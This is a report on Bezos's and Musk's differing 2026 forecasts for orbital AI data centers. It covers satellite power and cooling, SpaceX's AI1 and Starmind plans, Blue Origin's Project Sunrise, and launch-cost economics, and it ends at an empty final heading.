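# Bezos and Musk on how soon AI data centers will run in space

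## What Bezos and Musk said, and what an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is one or more satellites used mainly for computing and powered by their own solar panels. Several companies want to run artificial intelligence on such satellites. In May 2026, the founders of two rival American rocket companies commented on the idea within a day or two of each other. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told Forbes, "Data center in space is much easier than people may think." Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, told CNBC that the idea is "very realistic" but that a timeline of two or three years is "probably a little ambitious".

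### The two remarks

Bezos spoke live on 20 May 2026 from Blue Origin's rocket factory in Merritt Island, Florida, to Andrew Ross Sorkin of the morning program *Squawk Box*. CNBC (2026) published an unofficial transcript. Sorkin asked how realistic data centers in space are, and Bezos answered "very realistic" but said the timeline is harder to predict. He said that some of the proposed timelines are very short and "probably not right", and that people talk about two or three years. Sorkin said this was Musk's figure. "It's probably a little ambitious," Bezos replied, and guessed, charitably, that Musk calls for something in three years when he wants it in six. Bezos doubted that anyone knows the real date. He said launch must first become about ten times cheaper, and energy must become a bigger share of the cost of a data center on the ground.

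Musk's remark is harder to trace. Forbes' *Musk Vows Appeal After Losing $150 Billion OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) identifies the interviewer as Randall Lane, the magazine's chief content officer, and the place as a celebration dinner in Palo Alto, California. The dinner accompanied a Forbes list of American innovators that ranked Musk first, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk tops Forbes' list of America's 250 greatest innovators* reported. Ashraf (2026) reports the words about space in *SpaceX's Extraterrestrial Datacenter Vision*, a news story on the investors' site Stocktwits, whose headline shortens them to "Easier Than People Think". Musk reasoned that building on a large scale in orbit is routine because SpaceX already flies more than 10,000 of its Starlink internet satellites.

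Ashraf dates the remark to Tuesday, 19 May, but Musk may well have made it on the Monday. The story is time-stamped 8:23 p.m. Eastern, which is 5:23 p.m. in Palo Alto and early for a dinner to have made news. The 19th is a safe date for the report itself.

On 26 May the trade site Broadband Breakfast ran a short article titled *Bezos Says Space-Based Data Centers Two to Three Years Off* (2026). The headline is close to the opposite of what Bezos told Sorkin, although the article quotes him correctly, including the phrase "a little ambitious". A reader who saw only the headline would think Bezos shared Musk's schedule. It would be just as wrong to credit Bezos with a forecast of six years. He used that figure to illustrate how Musk sets targets, and he gave no date of his own in the interview.

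Both men had a financial stake in the answer. SpaceX was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Sorkin brought up the timeline because investors were excited about moving computing to space. The company has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, to approve up to one million computing satellites, a planned constellation called Starmind. Blue Origin has applied for more than 50,000 under the name Project Sunrise. Bezos therefore had reason to promote the field while casting doubt on a competitor's schedule, and Musk had strong reason to make the project sound easy. In its share filing that same month, where the law required it to be more guarded, SpaceX described its orbital data centers as resting on "unproven technologies", according to R&D World.

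### What goes into one

A data center on the ground is a building full of computers, with a grid connection, a cooling plant and fiber-optic cables. A satellite that does the same job has to carry a substitute for each of these.

An orbital data center gets its electricity from solar panels instead of the grid. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1.36 kilowatts of sunlight. A panel that turns a quarter of that into electricity produces about 340 watts per square meter, so a satellite that uses 100 kilowatts needs nearly 300 square meters of panels, somewhat more than the area of a tennis court.

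The chips can be much the same as those on the ground. Google, for example, has a research program called Project Suncatcher for running its own AI chips on satellites. But chips in orbit have to keep working under radiation that the atmosphere protects computers from on Earth, and no technician is there to replace dead chips or install newer ones.

An orbital data center also has to get rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, which moving air or water carries away on Earth. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality*, published in June 2026, explains that hot electronics in orbit cannot lose heat by convection because there is no air. The satellite therefore needs a radiator, a panel that sheds waste heat as infrared light. Cooling is difficult even though space is cold, contrary to what people tend to assume. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of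 the space-construction company Rendezvous Robotics, likened orbiting servers to "little volcanoes" when speaking to an Axios audience.

Finally, the satellite needs data links to receive requests and send back answers. When a job is too big for one satellite, several have to pass data among themselves. Designers plan to do much of this with optical links, which are laser connections between satellites or to the ground. In a building on Earth, thousands of chips can share a job over a few meters of cable, while separate satellites have to share it across open space as they move.

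Each of these parts adds weight that someone has to pay to launch, so arguments about orbital data centers often turn to how big the panels are.

### Why a dawn-dusk orbit suits it

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. In most such orbits, it spends roughly a third of that time in the planet's shadow, where its solar panels produce no power. A computing satellite there would have to shut down about fifteen times a day or carry heavy batteries.

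A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. The orbit passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so people underneath see the Sun rising or setting as the satellite goes over. Seen from the Sun, the satellite travels around the edge of the Earth and rarely goes behind it.

An orbit like that stays lined up with the Sun only because the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swivels the orbit. Without the swivel, the Earth's motion around the Sun would leave the orbit running through noon and midnight within three months. At the right height and tilt, the orbit swivels just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, which keeps pace with the Sun. Engineers call any orbit with this property sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night.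 Because the Earth's axis leans, satellites at the usual heights still pass briefly through shadow on each lap for some weeks around one of the solstices, so they need a modest battery.

Musk has argued that solar panels produce about five times as much energy in orbit as on the ground, R&D World reported, and a rough calculation supports this. In orbit, 24 hours of unbroken sunlight deliver about 33 kilowatt-hours to each square meter, whereas a flat panel in a sunny desert gets six or seven. JLL, a real estate firm whose research Axios quotes, points out that a constant supply removes the need for a grid connection, backup generators and building permits. Because the Sun is always on the same side of the orbit, the operator can keep the panels facing it and the radiator edge-on to it, facing dark sky.

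### Why companies are looking up at all

Orbital data centers attract interest because data centers have become harder to build on the ground. *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) cites a US Department of Energy estimate that data centers will use up to 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028, and describes a wave of local protests. Residents object to the strain on water and power supplies, higher utility bills, and the noise and size of the buildings in quiet rural places. Musk joked about the opposition in November, speaking by video to an investment conference in New York: "The pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high" (Rogers, 2026, *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*).

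Musk's more serious claim is that utilities cannot build power plants fast enough for AI, and that manufacturers cannot make gas and wind turbines fast enough either. He argued this in an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in February. In Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, Philip Johnston of Starcloud, a startup that builds orbital data centers, argues that each new data center on Earth costs more than the one before because developers use up the easy sites for energy projects first. Johnston has a commercial interest in that argument, but people without one see similar constraints. David Bader, a professor of data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, called looking to space "a necessity" in *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026).

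People complain both that electricity on the ground costs too much and that companies can't get enough of it at any price, or can't get it for years. If power is only expensive, an orbital data center has to cost less overall than one on the ground. But if power is unavailable, a company with idle chips might pay much more to run them in orbit. Musk emphasizes the shortage, while Bezos's conditions are about price.

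Even so, neither company has suggested that ground construction should stop. Bezos told Sorkin that the world will need as much capacity on Earth as it can arrange in the near term, and Blue Origin described Project Sunrise to the FCC as "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure". Companies want to go to orbit because power is scarce and neighbors are angry, but those reasons are very little help in predicting when satellites will be able to do the work.

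### Four milestones

A "data center in space" could be one small satellite or a fleet whose computers use as much power as a power station produces. This report therefore uses four milestones to distinguish between forecasts of when data centers will arrive there.

1. An AI chip working in orbit. A processor on a satellite runs an AI model and returns a result. This is behind us. Giella describes data processing on single satellites as already available, and mentions a dozen demonstration satellites for testing how to train AI models.

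2. A rack-class satellite. A rack is a cabinet of servers about as big as a large refrigerator, and a rack-class satellite has roughly the computing power of one, which means 100 to 150 kilowatts. That is a great deal for a spacecraft. The original solar wings of the International Space Station, which took several Shuttle flights to put up, supplied about as much. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expects the company's first computing satellite to fly in 2027.

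3. Cost parity. A unit of computing costs no more from orbit than from the ground. The fair comparison is total cost of ownership, meaning everything an operator spends to buy, house, power and run the computers over their working life, with the launch included. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, was talking about this milestone in November 2026 when he called it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centers would make economic sense in the next decade or two.

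4. Gigawatt scale. Orbital computing draws a billion watts or more in total, comparable to the largest sites on Earth. With rack-class satellites this takes between about 7,000 and 10,000 of them. SpaceX's whole Starlink fleet was around that size in May 2026, and it took years of launches to build up.

They need not come in this order. Giella cites a report from the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate conference, which suggests that companies may accept losses on early launches to gain experience. A rich enough company could reach gigawatt scale well before cost parity, particularly if it could not get that much power on the ground. Garman could also be right about the economics even if thousands of computing satellites were in orbit, operating at a loss.

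Bezos and Musk agree that processors can run AI in orbit, and both have companies that plan to launch a great many of them, but they disagree about how soon orbital data centers will reach gigawatt scale. In July Musk promised a large-scale deployment by 2028. He gave no wattage, but in the February interview he had predicted that within five years the AI launched into space each year would equal "the sum total of all AI on earth", so he is certainly thinking in gigawatts. Axios reports that Bezos envisions gigawatt-scale data centers in space within 10 to 20 years. Counted from 2026, that means between 2036 and 2046, which is eight to eighteen years after Musk's 2028 date.

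The meaning of "a little ambitious" also depends on the size of data center Bezos had in mind. Sorkin didn't specify a size when he asked about data centers in space, and neither did Bezos. If Bezos was thinking of gigawatt scale, then by his own estimate two or three years was too short by a factor of at least three, and he said "a little" out of politeness. If he was thinking of the first rack-class satellites, he may have meant it literally.

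## Musk's case: the hard parts already exist

Musk argues that orbital data centers are easy because SpaceX has already built most of one. He made the argument in a video with Ian Dahl, a Starlink engineer, on 8 June 2026, four days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript.

### A simpler satellite than Starlink

Musk compared his planned computing satellite with the Starlink internet satellites SpaceX already makes and said "the easier one to design for is the AI satellite". A Starlink satellite has huge phased-array antennas, which steer radio beams electronically, as well as dish antennas and many laser links. A computing satellite is mostly solar cells and a radiator. It needs some laser links, but Starlink can carry its answers to the ground. Dahl said that the chips take up little room and that the main engineering work is supplying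 power and getting rid of heat. SpaceX plans to do both with enlarged versions of equipment from Starlink V3, its newest internet satellite. Musk said that nothing in the design needs "some magic" that doesn't exist yet.

Musk can also fairly point to SpaceX's experience running satellites, because no competitor has run a fleet of anything like Starlink's size. SpaceX said in its 1 June share filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that Starlink satellites made up roughly three quarters of all active satellites that can maneuver. In 2025 they dodged possible collisions more than 1,000 times a day without human help. To deal with dead chips, SpaceX plans to run the hardware hard on the ground to weed out early failures, then use Starlink's software to move work away from any satellite that fails in orbit.

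Musk had less basis for talking in June as if V3 were proven, because no V3 satellite had flown. The first 26 reached orbit on 28 September, according to *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026), an article on a fan blog about Musk's companies. Starlink's record also provides little evidence of how server chips behave in orbit. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) accepts that Musk has the panels, radiators, lasers and mass production, and describes it as plausible that one satellite could run finished AI models. Its doubts are about training large models, which takes tens of thousands of closely linked chips.

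In the filing, SpaceX called orbital computing "an incredibly difficult technical challenge" that only SpaceX could solve at scale in the near term. A week later, Musk said it wasn't "a super hard problem" compared with what the company already does. The filing's description would help persuade investors that competitors can't follow, while Musk's would make a short schedule easier to believe.

### Why Musk expects power to run short

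Musk's other argument is the power shortage on the ground. He says turbine makers are sold out to 2030. SpaceX told investors that American electricity generation grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while data centers are going up much faster.

The shortage is real, but it is weaker evidence for Musk's case than he wants. If turbine makers have full order books, they are delivering turbines as fast as they can, so the supply of power keeps growing, though latecomers have to wait. American generation stayed flat for fifteen years largely because demand did. SpaceX itself says China's generation has lately grown about twice as fast as America's, which suggests that policy causes some of the delay.

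Musk's argument is stronger at larger scales. He eventually wants to put a terawatt of AI computing into space every year. That is 1,000 gigawatts, which he puts at twice the electricity the United States uses, and it is hard to imagine utilities connecting that much new demand each year. He also points out that the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilization that wants vastly more energy must eventually get it from space. This may well be right, but a limit that companies would hit at hundreds of gigawatts a year is a poor reason to expect a fleet in orbit in 2028.

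### The AI1 satellite

In June, Musk presented a draft of AI1, SpaceX's first design for a computing satellite. Unfolded, it would span 70 meters and stand 20 meters tall. Its computers would use 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 kilowatts sustained, about as much as one rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, which holds 72 AI chips. Musk assumed solar panels that produce 250 watts per square meter, so the peak load would require about 600 square meters of panels. The satellite would fly about 600 kilometers up and send data by laser at around a terabit per second.

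It would have up to 110 square meters of liquid-cooled radiator, with spare pumping loops and shielding against tiny meteoroids, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Musk assumed that each square meter sheds 1,400 watts, for a total of 154 kilowatts. That is just enough for the peak load, so the published figures are at least consistent.

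SpaceX's published specifications for AI1 leave out its mass, but *Starmind*, the company's web page about the constellation, lists 70 kilowatts per ton. AI1 would weigh about 1.7 tons if that figure uses sustained power, or 2.1 tons if it uses peak power. Either would be very light, given that an ordinary GB300 rack alone weighs well over a ton. Unless SpaceX strips the rack down, that leaves little mass for the panels, the radiator and the rest of the spacecraft.

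SpaceX's long-term plan calls for satellites that are even lighter for their computing power. The company told investors that it could launch 100 gigawatts a year, weighing about a million tons, using satellites with more than 100 kilowatts of computing per ton. The higher this ratio, called specific power, the less mass a company has to launch. At AI1's specific power, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh more than 1.4 million tons.

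Musk changed the design within six weeks. On 16 July he raised AI1's power to about 250 kilowatts at peak and 160 kilowatts on average, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories. The extra power lets the satellite carry Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack. Musk said that chips doing inference around the clock average about two thirds of their peak power, so a battery can help the panels cover the peaks. But even the 160-kilowatt average is more than the June radiator could shed, so the new version needs a bigger or hotter radiator and will probably weigh more.

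In August Musk said that SpaceX and Nvidia were working together to adapt the Vera Rubin rack for space (이, 2026, *머스크의 '우주 AI' 승부수…엔비디아 칩 위성 내년 첫 발사*, in a Korean technology newspaper). He called the result much simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter than a conventional rack (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026, *SpaceX称首批AI卫星明年年底发射，将独家采用英伟达芯片*, from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik). If SpaceX can build it, a lighter rack would solve much of the weight problem.

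SpaceX plans to make the satellites at a new plant in Bastrop, Texas, called the Gigasat Factory, which could grow to 11 million square feet, according to Quartz (2026). Musk expects the plant to be producing solar panels and satellites at "some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027. When he said this, SpaceX had started on the solar building but not the satellite building.

### The forecasts

Musk has made forecasts about several different milestones, and people tend to confuse them. At Davos in January, he called AI in space a "no-brainer" within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. He made two more predictions in the February interview that Fortune covered. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, gave his most recent date at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, as Griessel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Just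 Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*.

| Made in 2026 | By | What would happen | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Musk | AI in space, size not stated | Early 2028 to early 2029 | The Next Web |
| February | Musk | Space becomes the cheapest place for AI | August 2028 to February 2029 | Fortune |
| February | Musk | Each year's launches outdo all the AI on Earth | By February 2031 | Fortune |
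| 1 June | SpaceX | First computing satellites deployed | 2028 at the earliest | SpaceX |
| 8 June | Musk | Launches reach a rate of 1 gigawatt a year | End of 2027 | The Singju Post |
| 8 June | Musk | 10 gigawatts a year, then 100 | End of 2028, end of 2029 | The Singju Post |
| July | Musk | First computing satellite | By July 2027 | Giella |
| July | Musk | Large-scale deployment | 2028 | Giella |
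| 24 August | Musk | First satellite with Nvidia chips | October to December 2027 | 이 |
| 24 August | Musk | Large-scale deployment | 2028 | 이 |
| 10 September | Johnsen | First satellites | 2027 | Griessel |

The date for the first satellite has already slipped. In July Musk promised it within a year, and Basenor put prototype flights in early 2027. By late August Musk was aiming for the last three months of 2027. He still planned the large deployment for 2028, which leaves SpaceX at most fifteen months to go from its first satellite to a fleet.

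The new date also makes one of the June targets very hard to believe. At 120 to 160 kilowatts per satellite, a gigawatt a year would take 6,250 to 8,300 satellites, or 17 to 23 a day. SpaceX would have to reach that pace within three months of launching its first. But Musk told viewers to take the June figures "with a grain of salt" and said they were "not a promise".

SpaceX's filing is the most cautious of these sources, and it came out a week before the most ambitious one. The filing doesn't contradict Johnsen if the 2027 satellites are prototypes and regular deployment starts in 2028.

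If AI1 flies on time, Musk will have met the easiest forecast in the table. One satellite in late 2027 would show that a rack can work in orbit, but it would be little evidence that orbit can become the cheapest place for AI by early 2029, which is by far his boldest forecast for the next three years.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans "may not achieve commercial viability". The warning became news in April, when Reuters saw an early draft of the filing (The Star, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). It does not mean that SpaceX expects to fail. A long list of risks protects a company if investors sue later, and the same sentence also covers industry on the Moon.

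Some of SpaceX's more specific warnings are useful. It wrote that large numbers of computing satellites won't make economic sense unless it can reuse every part of Starship, its giant new rocket. It expects the satellites to wear out before the computers inside them, so it would have to throw away working chips. It also wrote that the timing of its plan to launch 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine", though Musk gave a date for that figure a week later.

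Single AI processors have already worked in orbit, although nobody has flown anything the size of AI1. SpaceX therefore overstated one of its warnings when it wrote that nobody has ever operated AI computing there, or even tried to.

The filing also describes a pay award for Musk of about 302 million shares in 12 installments. He can already vote with the shares, but to own them outright he must stay at the company while its market value passes a series of targets, and SpaceX must complete data centers off the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. That is a thousand times the 100 gigawatts a year in SpaceX's plan and, by Musk's comparison, about 200 times the electricity the United States uses. This target is so distant that the award gives him little reason to meet a 2028 date or to exaggerate how soon the data centers will be ready. The shares he already owns give him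 a much stronger reason to do either, because they gain value whenever investors believe in the project.

### Building on the ground in the meantime

SpaceX is also quickly building data centers on Earth. Its two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, together had about one gigawatt of computing power when it filed to sell shares. It brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days by reusing an old factory building. In May it agreed to rent part of this capacity to the AI company Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. In the third quarter SpaceX made $7.6 billion from AI, more than it made from Starlink, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

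Musk described even larger plans on 4 August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he called data centers a "trivial problem" next to rockets. SpaceX then had 1.4 gigawatts of computing. Musk's "tentative target" was enough power and cooling for 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and he thought SpaceX would get close to 15 even with delays. Five weeks later, Johnsen gave a range of 5 to 10 gigawatts.

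These plans cast doubt on the argument that limited power on Earth will drive computing into orbit. If SpaceX can reach even 5 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027, it has not yet run into that limit. In June, Musk's most optimistic target was to be launching one gigawatt a year into orbit by then, so by his own figures nearly all of SpaceX's computing would still be on Earth. He could answer that every gigawatt built now uses up scarce turbines and good sites, and so brings the limit closer. If SpaceX falls well short on the ground over the next year because it can't get electricity, Musk will have better evidence for going to orbit than he has now.

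Some of the satellite work may be useful on Earth first. On the day of the earnings call, Musk posted that SpaceX would adapt the satellite's computer design for its ground data centers, and he promised a large gain in efficiency, according to Basenor's *Starmind V1 in Data Centers* (2026).

### Musk's record on deadlines

Musk's dates slip, which is the usual objection to all of these. In 2011 he announced Falcon Heavy, a large rocket, and expected it to fly in about two years. It flew in 2018. In September 2019 he said he wanted Starship to reach orbit in less than six months. It put its first satellites into orbit seven years later.

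SpaceX did better in 2026. It told investors in June that Starship would start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and it did so in September. Musk also hoped for full reuse by the end of the year. In mid-November, the launch tower caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit, Kennedy reports. That was a big step toward full reuse, but SpaceX also has to fly such ships again, quickly and cheaply.

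The forecasts that held up were about a rocket that had already made twelve test flights. AI1 is closer to Starship in 2019, when it was a prototype that had never left the ground. When Musk announced his targets for AI1, the satellite was a draft design and SpaceX had not yet started on the factory that would make it.

Musk's defenders can reply that Falcon Heavy and Starship did eventually fly. Starlink also became the largest satellite fleet in history within three years of its first launches in 2019. Bezos offered a similar defense on CNBC, guessing that Musk asks for three years in order to get six. If so, Musk uses his dates to push his engineers, and outsiders should expect the work to take longer than he says.

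In July 2026 Musk promised a large-scale deployment by 2028, which gave SpaceX about two and a half years. If it takes twice that long, as Bezos suggested, the deployment will happen in the middle of 2031, five years before the earliest date Bezos has given for gigawatt-scale data centers in space. If the schedule slips as much as Falcon Heavy's did, the deployment will take about three and a half times as long as promised and happen in 2035, only a year before Bezos's earliest date.

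Pushing back Musk's date corrects his forecast only if nothing else in it is wrong. SpaceX largely controls when its satellites fly, and its record suggests they will fly eventually. But Musk's prediction that space will be the cheapest place for AI depends just as much on what a data center on the ground will cost by then, and SpaceX has far less control over that.

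## Bezos's case: it will happen, but two costs must change first

Bezos told Sorkin in May that the biggest advantage of space is free solar energy, with "no clouds, no weather". But he also said that energy is typically less than 15 percent of the total cost of ownership for a data center on the ground, because the chips cost so much, according to CNBC. He therefore thinks two things have to change first. Energy has to become a bigger share of the cost on the ground, which SpaceX can't control but Bezos expects to happen as chips get cheaper, and launch has to become about ten times cheaper.

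### How the two conditions work

Suppose a ground data center costs $100 million over its life, including $15 million for energy and, say, $70 million for chips. Moving the same computers to orbit saves at most $15 million on energy. For orbit to be cheaper, the launch, the solar panels, the radiator and the rest of the satellite together have to cost less than that, plus whatever the operator saves by not needing a building. Bezos evidently thinks today's launch prices cancel out the saving. He didn't say which rocket's price should fall by a factor of ten, and he gave no source for the 15 percent.

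Cheaper chips, one of Bezos's two conditions, would alone do very little to bring orbit closer to cost parity. If chips fall to half their price, the cost of the ground data center drops by $35 million to $65 million, and energy's share of it rises from 15 to 23 percent. But the orbital data center uses the same chips, so its cost also drops by $35 million, and free sunlight still saves only $15 million.

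Cheaper chips do help in less direct ways. Nobody can recover the chips from a dead satellite, so the owner loses less money if they were cheap. A company also loses less while its chips wait for a rocket. And a manager might take a risk on orbit to save up to 23 percent of the budget but not to save up to 15. More expensive electricity would help orbit far more directly, because it would increase the saving itself, but Bezos didn't predict that.

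Blue Origin's application to the FCC cites savings beyond the energy savings in Bezos's argument. These include the "lack of land or displacement costs" and the absence of a power grid, according to ISS Tracker's *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race*. They would let orbital data centers compete at a somewhat higher launch price than energy savings alone would.

On 17 June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, Bezos explained how he expects launches to get cheaper. Expensive launches force companies to build elaborate satellites that last a long time, he said in the Associated Press's *LIVE: Jeff Bezos speaks at the VivaTech conference in Paris* (2026). When launches get cheaper, satellites can be cheaper too, so companies order more launches, which give rocket makers more practice and let them cut prices again. Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, said the company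 wants to fly 100 times a year.

This reasoning is somewhat circular for data centers, because they need cheap rockets, and rockets get cheap by serving customers as big as data centers. Bezos seems to expect the early demand to come from other customers. He said that communications networks and national security missions already give rocket companies more orders than they can fill, and he listed orbital computing among the sources of future demand. Luxsure, a French website, reports that Bezos's view at the event was that cost, not physics, limits orbital data centers. Its account mentions cheaper satellites and solar cells as well as cheaper launch.

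### Why he still wants more data centers on the ground

Sorkin asked whether data centers in space change the case for spending so much on data centers on the ground. Bezos said no, because "the timeline is very different". Companies want computing now, and data centers in orbit can't supply much of it until both costs have changed.

Bezos had recent experience of the computing shortage as co-chief executive of Prometheus, an AI company that makes tools for engineers. Prometheus had just raised $12 billion, and he said a big part of its funding pays for computing. "Right now, compute is scarce enough that you get it where you can," he said on 11 June in CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026).

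Building on the ground is also fairly low-risk, even for someone who is sure that orbit will eventually be the better place for data centers. Operators replace AI chips every few years, so a company that fills a building with them in 2026 will probably have replaced them at least once by 2035. The building and its grid connection last longer, but they cost less than the chips.

Bezos is also less worried than Musk about finding places to build on Earth. In the same June interview he said that many towns will refuse data centers, and "That's okay, because there will be many areas that will say yes." Musk's case depends on power and willing communities running out on Earth. Bezos expects both to remain available, so he thinks data centers in orbit will have to become cheaper than those on the ground, which will take longer.

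### The forecast from Turin

Bezos gave his only forecast with a timeframe on 3 October 2025 at Italian Tech Week in Turin. He said the exact timing was hard to know, but "it's 10+ years, and I bet it's not more than 20 years" before "we're going to start building these giant gigawatt data centers in space" (Moss, 2025, *Jeff Bezos claims there will be gigawatt data centers in space*). He added that "giant training clusters", the data centers that train large AI models, would be better in space.

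News reports of Bezos's forecast were slightly imprecise. Reuters' *Data centres in space?* (2025) says gigawatt data centers will be built within 10 to 20 years, which is close to what he said. insideHPC's *Bezos* (2025) says one will be running within "10-plus years", but Bezos was talking about when construction would start. *Jeff Bezos sees orbital data centers as ‘next step’ in space* (Boyle, 2025) describes a gradual transition that would take more than ten years.

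Construction would start between 2035 and 2045 if counted from the Turin talk, or a year later if counted from 2026, when Axios repeated the forecast. A data center of that size takes time to assemble, so the first one could be finished later.

Bezos separately predicted in Turin that data centers in space would beat the cost of those on the ground "in the next couple of decades", which means by about 2045. This prediction has a latest date but no earliest one, so orbit could reach cost parity before or after anyone starts building a gigawatt data center there. People sometimes merge this with his gigawatt prediction into a single forecast that gigawatt data centers will be cheaper in orbit within 10 to 20 years, which isn't quite what he said.

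Bezos gave no date in the CNBC interview, so it doesn't strictly contradict any of this, but the tone is very different. If he still expected to wait at least ten years, he could easily have said so when Sorkin brought up Musk's estimate of two or three. Bezos said only that it was "probably a little ambitious".

He may have had a different milestone in mind, such as the first rack-class satellites. But that explanation doesn't fit his two conditions well, because both are about cost and a company can fly a few satellites without meeting either. He may also have become more optimistic. Blue Origin applied to launch its own computing satellites between the two interviews, and he told Sorkin that developments in space generally will "probably" come faster than most people think. Another possibility is that he was being polite about a competitor on live television.

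The likeliest explanation is that Bezos was speaking loosely in May about when computing satellites will start to fly in numbers, and that he still holds to the Turin dates for gigawatt scale and cost parity. His later remarks don't settle it. When David Faber of CNBC mentioned in June the possibility of data centers in space, Bezos answered "They will", and gave no date. In October he said that Blue Origin was working on such a project, according to the Russian business news site BFM.ru, in *Дата-центры переезжают в космос?*

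### Project Sunrise and TeraWave

Blue Origin had been developing the technology for more than a year before it announced a constellation, according to a late-2025 Wall Street Journal report summarized in OODA Loop's *Bezos’ Blue Origin working on orbital data center technology*. It applied to the FCC for Project Sunrise on 19 March 2026. The FCC listed the application on 17 April in *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), which means the agency found the paperwork fit to consider, not that it approved the project.

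The company wants to fly up to 51,600 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 kilometers up. Each ring of satellites on the same path would hold roughly 300 to 1,000. If every satellite were rack-class, the full Sunrise constellation would use between 5 and 8 gigawatts, which would make it about a twentieth the size of Starmind.

Blue Origin hasn't announced a timeline for Sunrise, as Giella notes, and it has asked the FCC not to impose one. According to the FCC notice, the company wants a waiver of section 25.164, which normally gives an operator six years from approval to launch half of its satellites and nine years to launch the rest. It also wants a waiver of section 25.165, which requires operators to post a bond that they can lose if they miss those deadlines. Blue Origin would have less need for these waivers if it expected to finish the constellation by the mid-2030s.

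Sunrise also depends on a second constellation. Blue Origin requested radio frequencies for Sunrise only to track and control the satellites, so it plans to send customers' data to the ground through TeraWave, a very high-bandwidth network that is meant to have more than 5,000 satellites. Bezos told Sorkin that TeraWave would serve a limited number of customers, such as governments, big businesses and the largest cloud companies. Blue Origin had launched no TeraWave satellites when it applied for Sunrise, according to AI Magazine's *Project Sunrise*. Quartz reports that it wants permission to start in the fourth quarter of 2027.

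*Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites* (Forrester, 2026) quotes a critic who complained that Sunrise depends on a communications network nobody has built, permission the FCC hasn't given, and "a rocket that's hardly flown". That rocket is Blue Origin's New Glenn, and one exploded on its launch pad shortly after the May interview, which strengthened the complaint. In August, Limp still hoped to return to orbit by the end of the year, according to *Blue Origin CEO shares latest updates as company revamps Cape Canaveral launchpad* (Starlust, 2026).

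If TeraWave's first satellites launch in late 2027 at the earliest, Blue Origin is very unlikely to have a large computing fleet in 2028, when Musk wants one. So Bezos's doubts about a two- or three-year timeline are at least consistent with his own company's schedule.

### Solar cells made from Moon dust

Bezos showed Sorkin a solar cell that Blue Origin had made from simulated regolith, the dust that covers the Moon. He said the simulant has the same composition as the real dust, including plenty of silicon, the main ingredient of most solar cells. He wants to make cells like this on the Moon. Companies could then use them to power data centers there, or "fling them into space" for data centers in orbit.

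His reason is that lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes 28 times less energy than lifting it off the Earth. He didn't show how he got the number, but it is about right. Escape speed is about 11.2 kilometers per second from the Earth's surface and 2.4 from the Moon's. Energy goes up with the square of speed, so a kilogram needs about 63 megajoules to leave the Earth and 2.8 to leave the Moon, which is 22 times less. A rocket leaving the Earth also loses more energy to air resistance and to stronger gravity during a longer climb. Including those losses, it needs around 9.4 kilometers per second to reach a low orbit, compared with about 1.8 at the Moon, and the ratio of the squares is 27.

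Energy is a small part of what a rocket launch costs, because 63 megajoules is only 17 kilowatt-hours, or a few dollars' worth of electricity. So launching from the Moon isn't 28 times cheaper. The main advantage is that the rocket can be much smaller. With a typical exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometers per second, propellant has to make up about 93 percent of the weight at liftoff from the Earth but only about 40 percent from the Moon. And because the Moon has no air, a long electric track could in principle throw cargo into space without a rocket.

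The figure also covers only the trip up from the Moon. Solar cells sent to low Earth orbit, where Sunrise would fly, would have to slow by about 3 kilometers per second on arrival or take the risk of braking in the atmosphere. The chips and the first factory would still come from Earth.

Bezos therefore can't be counting on Moon factories to make launch ten times cheaper in the next decade. They are part of his much older ambition to move heavy industry off the planet, which he argued at VivaTech is the only way to reconcile economic growth with a livable Earth (Davies and Hajdari, 2026, *Jeff Bezos at VivaTech*). He told Sorkin that making things from lunar material would begin that process. The cell is evidence that the chemistry can work with imitation Moon dust, but it has little bearing on whether orbital data centers arrive in 2029 or 2039.

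### Money on both sides

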